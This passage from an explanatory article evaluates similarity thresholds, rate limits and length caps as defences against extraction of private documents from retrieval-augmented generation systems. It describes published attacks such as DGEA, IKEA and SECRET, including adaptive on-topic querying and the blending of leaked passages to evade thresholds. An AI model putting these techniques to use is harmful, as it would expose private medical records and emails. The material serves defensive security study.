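# Similarity thresholds, query rate limits and input length caps as defences against extraction from retrieval systems

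## How does a retrieval system answer a question, and how can its documents be extracted?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection for each query, and a language model uses them to answer. The collection, or knowledge base, is often private, such as a hospital's medical records or a company's emails and manuals. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) say RAG is popular mainly because its answers are based on actual documents and because an operator can update those documents without retraining the model.

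The answers also contain text from the knowledge base, so someone with access only to the chat box can try to recover the documents by sending a series of queries. This is called an extraction attack. Operators can use three simple limits as defences. A similarity threshold withholds passages that match the query too poorly, a rate limit caps how many queries one user may send in a given time, and length caps restrict the size of queries and answers. Where each limit acts between question and answer determines what it can stop.

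### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages (usually called "chunks"), and an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding. An embedding is a vector, or long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The vectors go into a database. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's hosted search service, gives a default passage length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each passage overlapping the next by 400 tokens. With those settings, anyone who obtains one full passage also has half of each neighbouring passage.

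When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the retriever, the search component, compares that vector with the stored ones. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score runs from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. OpenAI's guide uses the question "When did we go to the moon?" as an example. A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0.65, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 0.43. A remark about a delicious moon cake scores 0.28, well above zero, although it has no bearing on the question.

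Some systems use Euclidean distance instead, the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors, where a smaller number means a closer match. For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, as one sees by expanding the square:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 × cos(a, b)

The moon cake's cosine of 0.28 gives a squared distance of 2 − 0.56 = 1.44, so a distance of 1.2. The lunar landing's cosine of 0.65 gives a squared distance of 0.70, so a distance of about 0.84. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so both measures rank passages identically, and a minimum cosine of 0.5 admits the same passages as a maximum distance of 1. Researchers report thresholds on both scales, and the formula makes their figures comparable.

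Next the retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the k best, which is called top-k retrieval. OpenAI's search service returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that to 50. The ranking is purely relative. If the knowledge base holds only a firm's rules on travel expenses and someone asks about the moon, the retriever still returns the k rules nearest to the question. Elastic's *Build approximate kNN search queries*, the documentation of a widely used search engine, warns that nearest-neighbour search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", even when those neighbours are far away. Default settings have tended not to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a guide to an older service with a shutdown date of August 2026, the service passed up to 20 passages to the model and had a default minimum score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

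When a retrieval system returns passages for every query, even one unrelated to its documents, it does little harm to genuine users, because a good model ignores passages that do not help. But it also lets an attacker retrieve something from the database with any text.

In the last step, the system joins the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's query into a single prompt, and the language model writes an answer to it. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the answer as a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q), where R(q, D) is the set of passages that the retriever picks from the knowledge base D for query q, ‖ means joining texts end to end, and M is the model. The user sees only the answer, but the model receives the private passages and the user's words as one text, and nothing in the formula prevents it from repeating the passages when a user asks for them.

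### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this research is nearly always an ordinary user. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes

 existing extraction attacks as exclusively user-side: someone registers, sends queries and reads the replies. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, spell out what such a person lacks. The attacker does not know which language model, operator instructions or embedding model the system uses, has not seen the documents, and cannot add to them.

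*Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) assumes a somewhat stronger attacker, who knows the embedding model and can run it but has no knowledge of the data. This matters for similarity thresholds because an attacker who can compute embeddings can check in advance how close a query will be to a chosen point. The paper considers an application exposed if it takes user input, replies automatically and allows repeated use, as most question-answering chatbots do.

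Each query must lead the retriever to passages that the attacker does not yet have and get the model to reproduce them rather than merely use them. Zeng and colleagues therefore built their queries from two parts, one for each purpose. The parts interfere with each other because the system computes one embedding for the whole query. When Zeng and colleagues made the instruction to the model very long, the retriever returned fewer distinct passages, probably because the instruction made up most of the text and the queries therefore resembled one another.

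Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. Over T queries the attacker collects answers A₁ to A_T, whose union is A, and tries to maximise

φ(A, D\*) − λ φ(A, D \ D\*)

D\* is the part of the knowledge base that the attacker wants, D \ D\* is the rest, and φ measures how much of a set of documents the answers cover, by shared wording or by meaning. The weight λ sets how much the attacker wants to avoid irrelevant material, which can cost money to collect. *SNAPRAG* (2026) points out that the output is roughly as long as the number of retrieved passages times their length, which makes extraction expensive on services that bill by use. At OpenAI's default settings, that would be up to 8,000 tokens per query.

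### Bulk extraction, targeted extraction and membership inference

If D\* is the whole knowledge base, the attack is bulk extraction, and its natural measure of success is coverage, the share of the knowledge base that the attacker has recovered. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a rival might do this to copy the database behind a paid medical or legal chatbot and build a competing product. They count a document as extracted when the text in an answer lies within a set distance of the original, so a copy with a changed capital letter or light paraphrasing still counts.

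In targeted extraction, D\* is one kind of record, such as phone numbers or the cases of patients with a certain disease. Coverage of the whole collection is a poor measure of the attacker's success here, because someone who recovers a few hundred phone numbers from half a million emails may have everything they wanted after extracting very little of the knowledge base.

Membership inference tests whether a document the attacker already holds is in the knowledge base, without recovering any text. Confirming this can itself be damaging if the document is a health record. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with natural-sounding questions that a system should answer correctly only if it can retrieve the document. About 30 questions per document were enough, at a cost of less than two cents. Extraction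 is a more serious threat to confidentiality, according to He and colleagues, because it reveals documents the attacker didn't know existed, whereas membership inference can only confirm the presence of documents the attacker already has.

### An early demonstration

An early study by Zeng and colleagues measured how readily a RAG system leaks. They built one knowledge base from about 500,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron, and another from HealthCareMagic, a set of about 200,000 dialogues between patients and doctors. The retriever returned two passages per query. They generated answers with each of three safety-trained language models: Llama-7b-chat, Llama-13b-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo.

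The bulk extraction attack used 250 queries whose retrieval part was random text from the web. The targeted attack used 250 queries aimed at personal details in the emails or at named diseases in the dialogues. In the table below, a verbatim excerpt repeats at least 20 tokens of the stored text. A close match scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts' wording appears in the same order.

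| Knowledge base | Model | Bulk: distinct passages retrieved | Bulk: verbatim excerpts | Bulk: close matches | Targeted: items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | Llama-7b-chat | 331 | 117 | 113 | 89 |
| HealthCareMagic | Llama-13b-chat | 331 | 86 | 89 | 41 |
| HealthCareMagic | GPT-3.5-turbo | 331 | 106 | 112 | 148 |
| Enron | Llama-7b-chat | 452 | 55 | 112 | 107 |
| Enron | Llama-13b-chat | 452 | 96 | 179 | 256 |
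| Enron | GPT-3.5-turbo | 452 | 122 | 208 | 205 |

(For the 122 excerpts in the last row, the paper's running text has 112.)

Retrieving the emails was easier than getting the model to repeat them. With two passages per query, 250 queries can retrieve at most 500 distinct passages, and queries made of random web text retrieved 452 distinct emails. These queries had nothing to do with Enron, but top-k retrieval returns the two nearest emails even when they are unrelated to the query. Raising the number of passages per query from one to four increased the amount retrieved much faster than the amount leaked. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the models could not reproduce so much text at once.

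Even 208 close matches are only about 0.04% of 500,000 emails. The experiment showed that the system reveals private text when asked, but it did not establish whether a patient attacker could extract most of a collection.

Later models were harder to prompt into repeating their passages. When He and colleagues ran earlier attacks against commercial models from 2025, most had limited success, and simple instructions not to disclose the documents often stopped them completely. The older methods extracted nothing from a system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He and colleagues' own attack, which adapts its instructions to the model and uses what it has already extracted to steer later queries, recovered 35% of the data. A model's tendency not to repeat its passages therefore offers some protection but is unreliable as the only defence.

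### Where the three limits act

The limits work outside the model. The system applies the rate limit and input length cap first, before it computes an embedding. The rate limit restricts the number of queries, which Qi and colleagues call T, and the input cap restricts the size of each query. After the retriever ranks the passages, the system drops any that fall below the similarity threshold before building the prompt, so those passages never reach the model and cannot leak from it. Finally, output caps limit the length of the answer.

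Cohen and colleagues reviewed six guardrails and rated whether each prevents an attack, mitigates it or has no effect. They rated similarity thresholds, rate limits (which they call API throttling) and limits on input size as mitigating the extraction of documents. Their reasons follow, where a jailbreak is a text that gets a model to disregard its rules.

| Limit | Why it helps | Why it does not prevent extraction |
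|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | One user can no longer probe the system over and over | The attacker can spread the queries over sessions under different users |
| Similarity threshold | The retriever no longer returns passages irrelevant to the query | The attacker can adapt inputs until they score high |
| Input size limit | Long jailbreaks do not fit | The attacker can find shorter ones |

The other three guardrails did no better. Human review and automatic filtering of inputs and outputs were also rated "mitigates", and controlling who may add documents does nothing against someone who only reads them.

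Cohen and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning and did not measure how much any of the limits reduces extraction. Their three-step scale also puts a limit that halves the leak in the same class as one that barely reduces it. Zeng and colleagues did test a distance threshold, and found that it trades privacy against performance. At least one rating looks generous given later work. Cohen and colleagues also credit thresholds with mitigating membership inference, but questions written to fit one particular document, like those of Naseh and colleagues, should score high against that document and pass the threshold.

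An attacker also needs something different to get around each limit: extra accounts for the rate limit, well-aimed queries for the similarity threshold, and a short jailbreak for the input cap. Someone who has one of these may lack the others, so Cohen and colleagues expect a combination of limits to make an attack harder, but not impossible.

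## How does a minimum similarity score block extraction, and how much does it block?

A similarity threshold adds a second condition to top-k retrieval. Write s(q, d) for the similarity score between query q and passage d, and τ for the threshold. The retriever then returns

R(q, D) = { d among the k best matches for q : s(q, d) ≥ τ }

To be retrieved, a passage must rank among the k most similar to the query and have a similarity score of at least τ. The threshold can only remove passages from the top k. If it removes all of them, the model answers without any private text.

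In the invented example below, a knowledge base holds a firm's travel rules. The retriever returns five passages per query, and the similarity threshold is 0.5. An employee asks whether the firm reimburses taxi fares from the airport, and an attacker sends a paragraph about gardening.

| Rank of passage | Score for the employee's question | Score for the off-topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
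| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Passages returned, no threshold | 5 | 5 |
| Passages returned, threshold of 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold cuts the employee's results from five passages to three and the attacker's from five to none, so the attacker has wasted a query. The two passages the employee loses may or may not have mattered, and the size of the loss depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

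Now suppose the attacker asks how much the firm pays for a hotel in Paris. The question is about travel rules, and the scores don't measure why someone sent it, so it scores much like the employee's question and several passages pass the filter.

### Why off-topic queries score low

Most directions in an embedding space have no documents near them. The cosine similarity between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 768 dimensions, a common size, the standard deviation is about 0.036, so a random direction almost never reaches 0.5 against a given passage. Embeddings of real text are less evenly spread, and unrelated texts often score somewhat above zero, as the moon cake does in OpenAI's example, but they still tend to score well below texts on the same subject.

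Attackers send off-topic text partly because they have not seen the documents and partly because they want each query to retrieve something new. To find new passages, an attacker using the Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), which Cohen and colleagues introduced, picks a point in the embedding space far from every passage already extracted, then assembles a string of tokens whose embedding is close to that point. This can work well under plain top-k retrieval, but a threshold rejects the passages retrieved this way when they are too far from the query.

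Moving away from known passages is also a poor way to find unknown ones, according to He and colleagues. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most points are almost equally far apart, so a step away from a few known passages usually leads to a region with no documents. Strings assembled by an optimiser also tend to be gibberish, and their embeddings lie far from those of natural text. The nearest passages may then be ones the attacker already has.

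A question about the knowledge base's subject has neither problem. Someone asking what the documents contain about diabetes has to mention diabetes, which moves the query's embedding towards the relevant passages.

### Six attacks with and without a threshold

Qi and colleagues ran six attacks on four knowledge bases: the HealthCareMagic dialogues, the Enron emails, a set of Harry Potter texts and a Pokémon encyclopedia. Their measure of retrieval effectiveness is

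effectiveness = distinct target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved, repeats included

For bulk extraction, every passage in the knowledge base is a target. The measure covers only what the retriever returns, whether or not the model repeats it. The table gives average percentages over the four knowledge bases.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
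| DGEA | Token strings aimed far from passages already extracted | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| R-EB | Token strings aimed at the embeddings of random encyclopedia sentences | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | Varied sentences, then guesses at the text next to extracted passages | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions about the subject | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| R-TK | Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| R-TT | Grammatical sentences with random content | 11.7 | 6.0 |

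The similarity scores explain most of this pattern. On HealthCareMagic, R-EB and DGEA mostly retrieved passages that scored around 0.2, while the scores for CopyBreak and IKEA centred on about 0.4. A threshold between those values removes much of what R-EB and DGEA retrieve but leaves much of the text that CopyBreak and IKEA reach.

Qi and colleagues also varied the threshold from −1, which admits everything, to 0.7. Thresholds up to 0 made no difference because nearly all scores were positive. At 0.3, DGEA, R-EB and the two random attacks became notably less effective, but CopyBreak and IKEA declined much less. At 0.5 and 0.7, effectiveness was close to zero for nearly every attack, but recall for genuine questions also fell sharply between 0.3 and 0.7.

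The paper does not state which threshold produced the averages in the table. It was probably near 0.3, since thresholds up to 0 had no effect in the sweep and thresholds of 0.5 or more blocked almost all extraction.

The rise in IKEA's effectiveness from 24.5% to 31.3% under the threshold does not necessarily mean that it extracted more text. Effectiveness is the share of retrieved passages that are distinct, so it can rise even when a threshold reduces the number of distinct passages. Suppose that an attack retrieves 1,000 passages, of which 245 are distinct, so its effectiveness is 24.5%. If a threshold cuts this to 700 passages, of which 219 are distinct, effectiveness rises to 31.3% although the attacker has 26 fewer distinct passages. The threshold may also have changed IKEA's questions, because IKEA bases later questions on earlier answers and tries another subject after an empty one.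 The averages do not separate the two effects.

For the attacks whose effectiveness fell, the same reasoning gives a minimum loss. With the same number of queries and the same k, a threshold cannot increase the total number of passages retrieved. The number of distinct passages must therefore fall by at least as large a proportion as the effectiveness does:

- DGEA lost at least 61% of its distinct passages.
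- R-EB lost at least 50%.
- CopyBreak lost at least 15%.

Attackers can recover some of the effectiveness they lose to a threshold. When Qi and colleagues changed each attack so that new queries also had to differ from earlier ones, DGEA's effectiveness behind the threshold rose from 24.0 to 30.4, R-EB's from 28.7 to 36.8, and IKEA's from 31.3 to 36.5. CopyBreak gained only one point. The modified DGEA was still less than half as effective with the threshold as without it (30.4 versus 67.2).

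The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a Chinese and a Vietnamese medical collection, using a multilingual embedding model and keeping the other settings. The threshold reduced DGEA's effectiveness from 51.0 to 29.0 in Chinese and from 39.5 to 19.5 in Vietnamese, but reduced IKEA's by only about two points in each. The effectiveness of random tokens barely changed, going from 15.0 to 14.8 in Chinese and staying at 7.5 in Vietnamese, although it had fallen by almost half in the English tests. One plausible explanation is that random tokens score higher under the multilingual model, so the same threshold no longer rejects them.

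### Does it help to hide the embedding model?

DGEA requires the attacker to compute embeddings. On the Enron emails, Qi and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three embedding models, one for the attacker and one for the retriever. DGEA did well when both used the same model and much worse otherwise. CopyBreak and IKEA did about equally well in every pairing, because they use natural sentences, whose meaning any competent model captures. This may be why DGEA came first in the benchmark without defences, while He and colleagues, who assume that the attacker does not know the embedding model, found that moving away from known passages worked worse than random sampling.

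Keeping the model's name secret therefore offers some protection against the attacks that thresholds already stop best. It may not stay secret, though. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identify the embedding model of a search system from a list of candidates. The attacker has a copy of the documents, runs each candidate model on them, and compares the results with what the target system returns. The comparison uses the Jaccard index of two sets A and B:

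J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two systems each return five documents and have three in common, the union has seven documents and J is 3/7, or 0.43. The right model should give J = 1 for every query, so the attacker can rule out a candidate as soon as one query gives a lower value. Useful queries include strings of random characters, instructions that contain no question, and questions about the system itself, all of which lie in unusual parts of the embedding space.

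Raelijohn and colleagues found that some queries still distinguished the candidate models when the system used a threshold, even though queries so far from the documents should retrieve nothing. Their attack identifies the model but copies no text. It also assumes that the documents are public, so it cannot be used directly on a private collection. An attacker who did learn the model could compute how close a planned query is to any passage they already have, and adjust the query before sending it.

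### On-topic attacks

An on-topic attack uses queries that resemble genuine questions about the knowledge base's subject. The main example is the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA), which Wang, Qu and colleagues designed in *Silent Leaks* (2026) to work without jailbreaks or requests to repeat documents. The attacker starts from the system's subject, which is usually public. Patients know, for example, that a medical chatbot answers medical questions. A language model lists concepts related to the subject and writes a natural question about each. The attacker avoids concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers, and moves from concepts that worked to related ones until the answers start to repeat.

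These questions contain no instruction to copy text, which would pull the embedding away from the subject. The attacker also steers towards regions of the knowledge base where many passages score highly. Wang and colleagues assume that when a question and its answer are close in meaning, many stored documents lie nearby. They tested this by counting the documents that scored above 0.45 for each question. The correlation between this count and the similarity of question and answer was 0.65 for medicine, 0.55 for Harry Potter and 0.64 for Pokémon. So an attacker who sees only the answers can find the dense regions, where passages are the least likely to fall below a threshold.

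In their main experiment the attacker had 256 queries. They measured extraction efficiency, which they define as

efficiency = distinct passages retrieved by answered queries / (k × number of queries)

Efficiency has a fixed denominator, so a threshold cannot inflate it by returning fewer passages. Without defences, IKEA's efficiency was 0.87 on HealthCareMagic, compared with 0.41 for DGEA. The two scored 0.67 and 0.27 on Harry Potter, and 0.61 and 0.29 on Pokémon.

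This is the opposite order from the benchmark, where DGEA scored 60.9 without a threshold and IKEA scored 24.5. The difference in formulas does not explain the reversal, because the two measures are equal when every query returns k passages and gets an answer. The experiments also used different embedding models, language models and retrieval settings, and Wang and colleagues designed IKEA, while Qi and colleagues tested it as outsiders. Qi and colleagues suggest that IKEA's varied topics did not always produce varied questions. How fast IKEA collects new passages is therefore uncertain, but both papers support the claim that its questions are close to the documents.

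Staying on topic does not guarantee high efficiency. When Wang and colleagues had a language model brainstorm questions with no other method, efficiency on HealthCareMagic was 0.45. Choosing each question to be as far as possible from earlier retrievals lowered it to 0.25. IKEA reached 0.88 in the same comparison, with input filters in place.

These figures count passages that the retriever found, but IKEA's answers repeat little of them word for word. On HealthCareMagic, answers averaged 0.28 on ROUGE-L for overlap in wording with their best-matching passage, and 0.71 for similarity in meaning. The passages found can also be a small share of the collection. If each query returns four passages, 256 queries return at most 1,024. An efficiency of 0.87 then means about 890 distinct dialogues out of 112,000, or 0.8%. For the Pokémon collection of about 1,270 entries, an efficiency of 0.61 means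 roughly half the entries.

The paraphrased answers are still useful to an attacker. When Wang and colleagues gave them to the language model DeepSeek-v3 as reference material, it answered 92% of multiple-choice questions about Pokémon correctly. With the output of DGEA, an attack that input filters had blocked completely, it answered 17% correctly. In a more demanding test, they built a substitute retrieval system from the answers to 512 queries. This system answered 43% of such questions correctly, so the copy was usable but incomplete.

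Hiding the subject of the knowledge base would not help much. An attacker who does not know the subject can guess it by asking general questions and comparing the system's answers with those of an ordinary model that has no access to the documents. When IKEA started from such a guess, its efficiency on HealthCareMagic was 0.83 instead of 0.88, and it was almost unchanged on the other two collections.

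### A threshold that changes at random

A fixed threshold did little against IKEA in the benchmark, but a random one did more. Wang and colleagues tested a form of retrieval based on differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit what an output can reveal about any single record. For each query, the system drew a similarity threshold at random and returned the passages above it instead of a fixed number of top matches. The draw used the exponential mechanism, which makes better values more likely to be drawn. The privacy budget controls how strongly the draw favours better values, and their setting of 0.5 made it quite noisy.

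The table shows extraction efficiency without and with the random threshold. RAG-Thief is an earlier version of CopyBreak.

| Attack | HealthCareMagic | Harry Potter | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA | 0.93 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.55 |
| DGEA | 0.47 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.30 |
| RAG-Thief | 0.13 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |

On HealthCareMagic, IKEA lost 41% of its efficiency and DGEA only 17%. Part of IKEA's loss comes from the system returning 21% fewer passages on average. If that average also applied to the attack queries, it would account for about half of the loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect on IKEA to the noise disturbing its search. The attacker uses the distance between question and answer to decide where to search next, and this distance becomes a less reliable guide when the amount of text behind an answer varies at random.

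Even so, IKEA's efficiency with the random threshold in place (0.55) was higher than DGEA's with no defence (0.47). The effect was also uneven, with IKEA losing only 12% on Harry Potter.

### Searching around a passage that has already leaked

An attacker can also get past a threshold by using passages the system has already disclosed. SECRET, an adaptive attack by He et al., works this way. The attacker first sends random natural text, such as pieces of Wikipedia, until a document leaks. A language model then blends the leaked document with elements of an unrelated text to make a query that retrieves the document's neighbours. When a neighbourhood stops yielding new documents, the attacker returns to random text to find another. The attacker therefore needs off-topic queries only to find a starting point in each neighbourhood.

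Their geometric model shows why this suits the attacker. Suppose that related documents form clusters, that any two documents in a cluster are at most γ apart, and that each blended query lies within δ of the leaked document behind it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the query to any document z in that cluster satisfies

distance(query, z) ≤ δ + γ

He and colleagues use this bound to show that, when clusters lie far enough apart, the retriever returns only documents from the same cluster. The bound also implies that if the maximum distance is set to at least δ + γ, it won't block any of the blended queries from reaching their cluster. To interfere with the attack, the operator has to set the maximum below the spread of a group of related documents, and genuine questions about that group may then fail too.

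The experiment used 1,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues, and the retriever returned 10 per query, so seeing the whole collection takes at least 100 queries. The experiment measured success as the share of documents extracted after exactly 100 queries. A document counts as extracted if the edit distance between the original and the copy, scaled to a range from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. This test is much stricter than IKEA's, since the model has to reproduce nearly the whole text.

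With a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.85, SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the dialogues, or about 246, in 100 queries. He and colleagues estimated that the same threshold removed about half of the relevant documents. They based this estimate on questions that GPT-4o wrote about ten of the dialogues. The average distance between these questions and the documents they concerned was 0.857.

The paper does not name the language model behind this result, so the extraction rate without a threshold is uncertain. The most likely figure is 28.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the default model in the paper's other robustness tests. Across the four models attacked, extraction without a threshold or defensive instructions ranged from 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30.4% for DeepSeek-V3. If the baseline is 28.6%, the threshold prevented about a seventh of the extraction while rejecting about half of the matches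 that genuine users need. A blended query resembles a stored dialogue in style and length as well as subject, so it may well score higher for similarity to other dialogues than a short question does.

For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.85 corresponds to a cosine of 0.64. This is nominally stricter than the 0.5 at which nearly all attacks failed in the benchmark, yet it weakened SECRET only slightly. The attacks differ, and the similarity scales may differ too. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a question and the document it came from had a typical cosine of about 0.63. Wang and colleagues, using another embedding model, treat anything above 0.45 as highly similar. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how genuine questions score under the same model. He and colleagues agree that a small enough maximum distance would block most extraction, because the attacker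 cannot see the documents.

### Retrieval from a knowledge graph

Some systems store a graph as well as passages. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model reads the documents in advance, lists the people, places, diseases and other entities in them, and writes descriptions of the entities and their relationships. The retriever compares a query with the entity descriptions and returns the closest entities, along with the relationships and source text connected to them.

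Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked such graphs built from 5,000 documents each. They sent 250 bulk queries to the medical graph, each pairing a short unrelated phrase with a request for the retrieved entities. On average, a query retrieved 18 entities, 43 relationships and 22 pieces of source text. With the language model Qwen-Turbo, the answers disclosed 72.8% of the retrieved entities and 68.3% of the relationships. Targeted queries that named diseases disclosed similar shares, 68.6% of the entities and 72.3% of the relationships.

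When Liu and colleagues raised the minimum cosine score, both kinds of extraction fell significantly. For bulk extraction, this fits the results for ordinary passages, because the attacker's phrases were unrelated to medicine. Graph retrieval could also magnify the effect, since a rejected entity no longer brings in the material connected to it. But an entity that passes can bring in a lot of text that is not itself similar to the query.

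A query that names a disease looks much like a patient's question, so the fall in targeted extraction is weaker evidence that a threshold separates attackers from users. At a threshold of 0.8, the system retrieved almost no context for most queries, and the model had to answer from its general knowledge.

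## What does a similarity threshold cost in answer quality, and how should it be set?

A threshold harms genuine users when the passage that answers their question scores below it. The retriever then withholds that passage from the model, even if it is the best match in the knowledge base. This is most likely with short, vague or oddly worded questions, because the score compares two texts and these questions have little in common with their answers. For example, "what about taxis?", sent to a travel-rules system, contains only one useful word for the embedding model to match.

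*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that NIER, an engineering company, built with the University of Bologna so that railway engineers could question three technical specifications, one of them 701 pages long. Early testers got more invented answers when they asked what an acronym meant and the search returned poor matches. Follow-up questions also caused difficulty, because a question like "What is the adaptation layer you mentioned before?" makes sense only with the earlier conversation. In a later version, a language model rewrites each question using the conversation, and the retriever searches with the rewritten text. The rewritten form of the example names the two communication standards that the layer connects, so it should score higher against the right passage.

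### Declining to answer

A threshold also helps users, since the system can reply that it found nothing relevant when no passage scores high enough. The operator has to build in this reply, because a model given a question without passages will usually answer from its training, and the user may think the answer came from the documents. Weak passages can be just as misleading. The railway system made up more information when the retrieved text was partly or wholly unrelated to the question, and rephrasing the question did not always help.

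The railway system therefore sends a standard refusal if the average cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved passages (usually three) is below 0.3. It then compares the model's answer with the passages in the same way and withholds the answer if the average is below 0.5. The developers chose both thresholds after testing. They wanted to keep the system on railway topics, and did not test the checks against extraction.

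Applying a similarity threshold to the average score can make a system refuse questions that it could answer with a per-passage threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and three passages score 0.62, 0.12 and 0.10. Their average is 0.28, so the system refuses, although the top passage may well contain the answer. A per-passage threshold would keep that passage and drop the other two. Three mediocre passages scoring 0.31 each would pass either test.

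Five testers asked the first release 108 questions and reported unnecessary refusals. The developers then added keyword search to the retriever and changed the model's instructions, and the testers found that the refusals had improved. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better retrieval. Keyword search might cause new refusals under an averaging rule, because a passage that contains the right acronym can have a low cosine similarity and lower the average.

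A clear "nothing found" message also helps attacks such as IKEA, which use refusals to avoid wasting queries. Replacing the message with a general answer would give little protection, because IKEA also uses irrelevant answers this way, and genuine users would lose the warning.

### Measurements of the cost

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues varied the maximum distance from 0 to 1.2 and measured both leakage and performance. At 0 almost nothing can pass, so the language model, Llama-2-7b-chat, works alone. For the medical dialogues they measured performance with ROUGE-L on held-out examples. For the Enron emails they used perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

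perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Stricter distance thresholds reduced leakage but harmed performance. Zeng and colleagues concluded that operators should choose the threshold for their own application by attacking their own system (red teaming).

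Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in GraphRAG. They used ROUGE to compare answers to 100 medical questions from a test set with the reference answers. Scores fell as the minimum cosine similarity rose, up to 0.8, where the system retrieved almost nothing for most questions.

ROUGE is a weak measure of the loss in answer quality because it rewards shared wording. A sound answer in different words scores low, and a fluent answer with no evidence behind it can score well by sharing phrases with a real doctor's reply. An average over all questions also hides which users get worse answers. Patients writing to a doctor tend to describe their symptoms at some length, which gives the embedding model more detail to match, so both experiments provide little evidence about three-word questions.

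Raelijohn and colleagues measured retrieval without a language model. They used MS MARCO, a benchmark that pairs real questions from Bing with web passages people judged relevant. For each question the system returned up to 1,000 passages, and recall is the share of the relevant passages that it returned. The table shows recall at four minimum cosine similarities, and how many passages per question remained at the strictest.

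| Embedding model | Recall at 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.75 | Passages left at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 998.6 |
| gtr-t5-base | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.769 | 36.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.818 | 0.394 | 11.9 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.739 | 0.340 | 29.7 |
| LaBSE | 0.542 | 0.146 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.0 |

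LaBSE's collapse matters less in practice because few operators would choose this model to find passages that answer questions. It was trained to match sentences with their translations. Even at a threshold of 0, it missed almost half of the relevant passages.

Recall over 1,000 passages also overstates the loss for a RAG system, which gives the model perhaps ten. Raelijohn and colleagues also report mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is closer to this use. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if the top ten contain no relevant passage. A threshold removes passages from the bottom of the list without changing the ranks of the others, so MRR falls only when the first relevant passage is below the threshold.

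The thresholds reduced MRR much less than recall. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a threshold of 0.6 reduced recall by 15% but MRR by less than 2% (from 0.305 to 0.300). At 0.75, recall fell by 59% and MRR by 31%. For gtr-t5-base, even a threshold of 0.75 reduced MRR by only 2.5%, although it removed 96% of the returned passages. Most of the relevant passages that the thresholds removed were ranked too low for a language model to have received them.

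### Why a threshold does not carry over to another embedding model

At 0.75, one of these models loses nothing and another loses more than half of its recall. The reason lies in how developers train embedding models. A common method, which the makers of the E5 models used, is contrastive learning. The model scores a question against the right passage and a set of wrong ones, and training reduces the loss

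loss = −log( exp(s⁺/t) / Σ exp(sⱼ/t) )

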